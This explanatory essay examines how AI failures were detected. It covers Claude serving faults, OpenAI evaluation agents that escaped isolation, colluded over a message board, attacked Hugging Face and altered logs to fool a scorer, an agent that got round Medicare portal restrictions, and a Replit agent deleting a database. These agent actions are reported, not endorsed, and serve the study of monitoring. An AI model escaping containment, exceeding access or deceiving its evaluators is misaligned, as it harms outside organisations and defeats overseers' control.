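Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a month of complaints about Claude to the systems that run it.

- From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers.
- On August 25, a faulty setting caused some servers to insert wrong tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.
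- At about the same time, new code exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token from consideration.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had missed the faults, partly because, Anthropic says, Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

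A fault that affects so few requests would be hard to see in an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of benchmark questions correctly, and misrouting cuts that to 40% for 0.8% of the questions. The overall score drops to 79.7%, but on a benchmark with 1,000 questions, chance alone can move the score by about 2.5 percentage points either way. A test on a separate copy of the model might not go through the faulty routing, so Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

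On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the routing error more common. In the worst hour, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Users who reached the wrong server were likely to stay on it, while others noticed nothing, so the complaints seemed contradictory. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, particularly those that users hadn't reported, so the engineers had fewer examples to investigate.

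Anthropic fixed the character fault on September 2. It began deploying a fix for the routing error on September 4 but didn't finish rolling it out on its own platform until September 16. On September 4, Anthropic also reverted the code that exposed the compiler bug for Claude Haiku 3.5, but a notice in its *Model output quality* (2025) shows it was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on September 12.

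A simple check on live replies could have flagged Thai characters in an English conversation, though it would also have flagged some translations. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. Misrouted requests are harder to detect from the reply, which may be only slightly worse than usual. A more direct test would have been to record the type of server that handled each request and compare it with the type the request needed.

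### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

Claude Code users encountered a similar set of overlapping faults in spring 2026, although Anthropic had planned more sensitive tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the faults to three changes.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before it answers. In its tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change to users, then reversed it on April 7 after complaints.

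A change on March 26 introduced a bug. The software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it did so again on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several types of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on April 10.

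On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance with the instruction in place. Anthropic's post doesn't include that test's size, so part of the drop could be chance, but restoring the old prompt on April 20 was an easy precaution.

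Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints, which were already public, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on April 14, nine days before the company's explanation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users described very different symptoms, depending on when they used the product and which features they used.

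A guard that checked each reply for harmful content would not have caught these faults, because the replies broke no content policy. The reasoning bug also raised costs by preventing the software from reusing stored parts of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. An alert on unusual cost per session might have revealed the bug before anyone had assessed the quality of the answers.

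Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, while Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for automated review, but Anthropic already knew the change had a bug, and it doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms on sound code.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally evaluating how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them, communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from July 11 to 13.

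On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an OpenAI security alert flagged unusual activity on the company's internal systems, and the next day investigators connected it to Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

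OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began, but staff had seen related behavior much earlier. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident, closed the weaknesses it had found and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board or its importance. Better detection alone would not have fixed this, because the information also had to reach someone who could stop the tests.

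OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The safety classifiers and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products were also off, so the attack isn't evidence that those guardrails fail.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because some agents wrote openly that they might be exceeding their permission. However, OpenAI used the incident to improve how well the monitor detects the same types of behavior, so replaying the incident is an easy test. The post also doesn't give a false positive rate, and staff might have dismissed this alert if nearly all such alerts were false.

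OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar claim about the guardrails in its products. In an evaluation designed after the incident, using the standard ChatGPT setup and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. This suggests that the test conditions contributed to the behavior, although OpenAI ran the comparison itself.

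Outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research also studied the incident, using about 1,300 agent transcripts from OpenAI, mostly from July 7 to 13. According to Forlini, they found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also tried to alter the logs of their own actions to deceive the evaluation's automatic scorer. Monitoring that relies on such logs needs a copy the agents can't change.

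OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's statement that this happened "during an internal evaluation". The agent was looking up public spending on medicine, and when the portal refused some of its requests, it found a way around the restrictions. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI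 found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it during a review of past agent activity and recorded it by August 12, but did not notify the government until September 10. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on emails and text messages that the government released on November 23. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

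OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged that the company should have notified the affected organizations much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had not detected the breach.

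In September, Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that ministers knew of possible visits by OpenAI's agents to three government websites besides the Medicare portal and considered these visits entirely normal. As the investigation continued, OpenAI confirmed by the October hearing that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, including the Medicare portal, and that some of this data was not public.

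The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this case can't show how well those safeguards work. The government might have caught the breach with an alert triggered when refused requests were followed by access to non-public files, provided someone read the alert promptly.

### Time to detection

In the table, detection means that the responsible company recognized the failure or began investigating it. If the company gives only the date of a fix, the detection time is an upper limit.

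| Failure | Setting | Who noticed first | Onset to detection | Could a check on one message or action have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada: wrong refund rule | Customer use | Customer | 89 days | Yes, with the current policy page |
| Replit: deleted database | Customer use | Customer | About 2 days | Yes, with a permission check |
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | Customer use | Users and OpenAI staff | 3 days | Only extreme replies |
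| Claude: misrouted requests | Customer use | Users | 3 to 4 weeks | Not from the reply alone |
| Claude: stray characters | Customer use | Users | At most 8 days | Yes |
| Claude: compiler bug | Customer use | Users | At most 10 days for Haiku 3.5 | Only obvious errors |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | Customer use | Users | Deliberate change, reversed after 34 days | No |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Customer use | Users | At most 15 days | Not from the reply alone |
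| Claude Code: shorter replies | Customer use | Users and Anthropic staff | At most 4 days | No |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Internal evaluation | Hugging Face | 9 days | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | Internal evaluation | OpenAI | At most 54 days | Possibly |

The Replit figure measures the time from Lemkin's post to Masad's reply, because the exact time of the deletion is uncertain. For Air Canada, the count starts with the first known wrong answer. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened and 30 days after OpenAI recorded it.

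Failures that users could easily recognize tended to be discovered sooner. A missing database is obvious to its owner, and millions of people saw GPT-4o's flattery. Misrouted requests were harder to notice because they still produced answers, only worse ones, and Moffatt had no reason to doubt the refund rule until Air Canada refused to apply it.

### Limits of case reports

These cases became public because someone sued or posted a complaint, or because a company or government had to explain what happened. A customer who loses $40 because of a shop's chatbot is unlikely to sue or complain publicly. Even serious incidents often stay private. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of security incidents involving its agents, but only some of those incidents had become public.

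Case reports also leave out most of the successes. If a permission check had blocked the deletion of Lemkin's database, there would have been little to report. Seven failures therefore don't show that guardrails rarely work.

The detection times are also biased, because the table includes only failures that someone has found. Suppose half of all faults are found within three days and the other half after two years. A table of faults that began in the past year would include only the first half, with an average detection time under three days. The true delays could therefore be much longer than those in the table.

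These cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, which requires a count of all the occasions on which a failure could have happened. Replit's case is one deletion out of an unknown number of agent sessions. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of agent runs, but its figures don't yield a rate either, because one incident can involve hundreds of agents, as the Hugging Face attack did, and many runs may never have contacted an outside website.

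Incident databases collect more cases but have the same problems and add errors of their own. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. A count of entries also depends on what people choose to report. If a database listed 50 failures of coding agents and five of airline chatbots, programmers might just be more likely to post about their problems. If the total doubled in a year, agents might have become less reliable, companies might have deployed twice as many, or journalists might have paid more attention.
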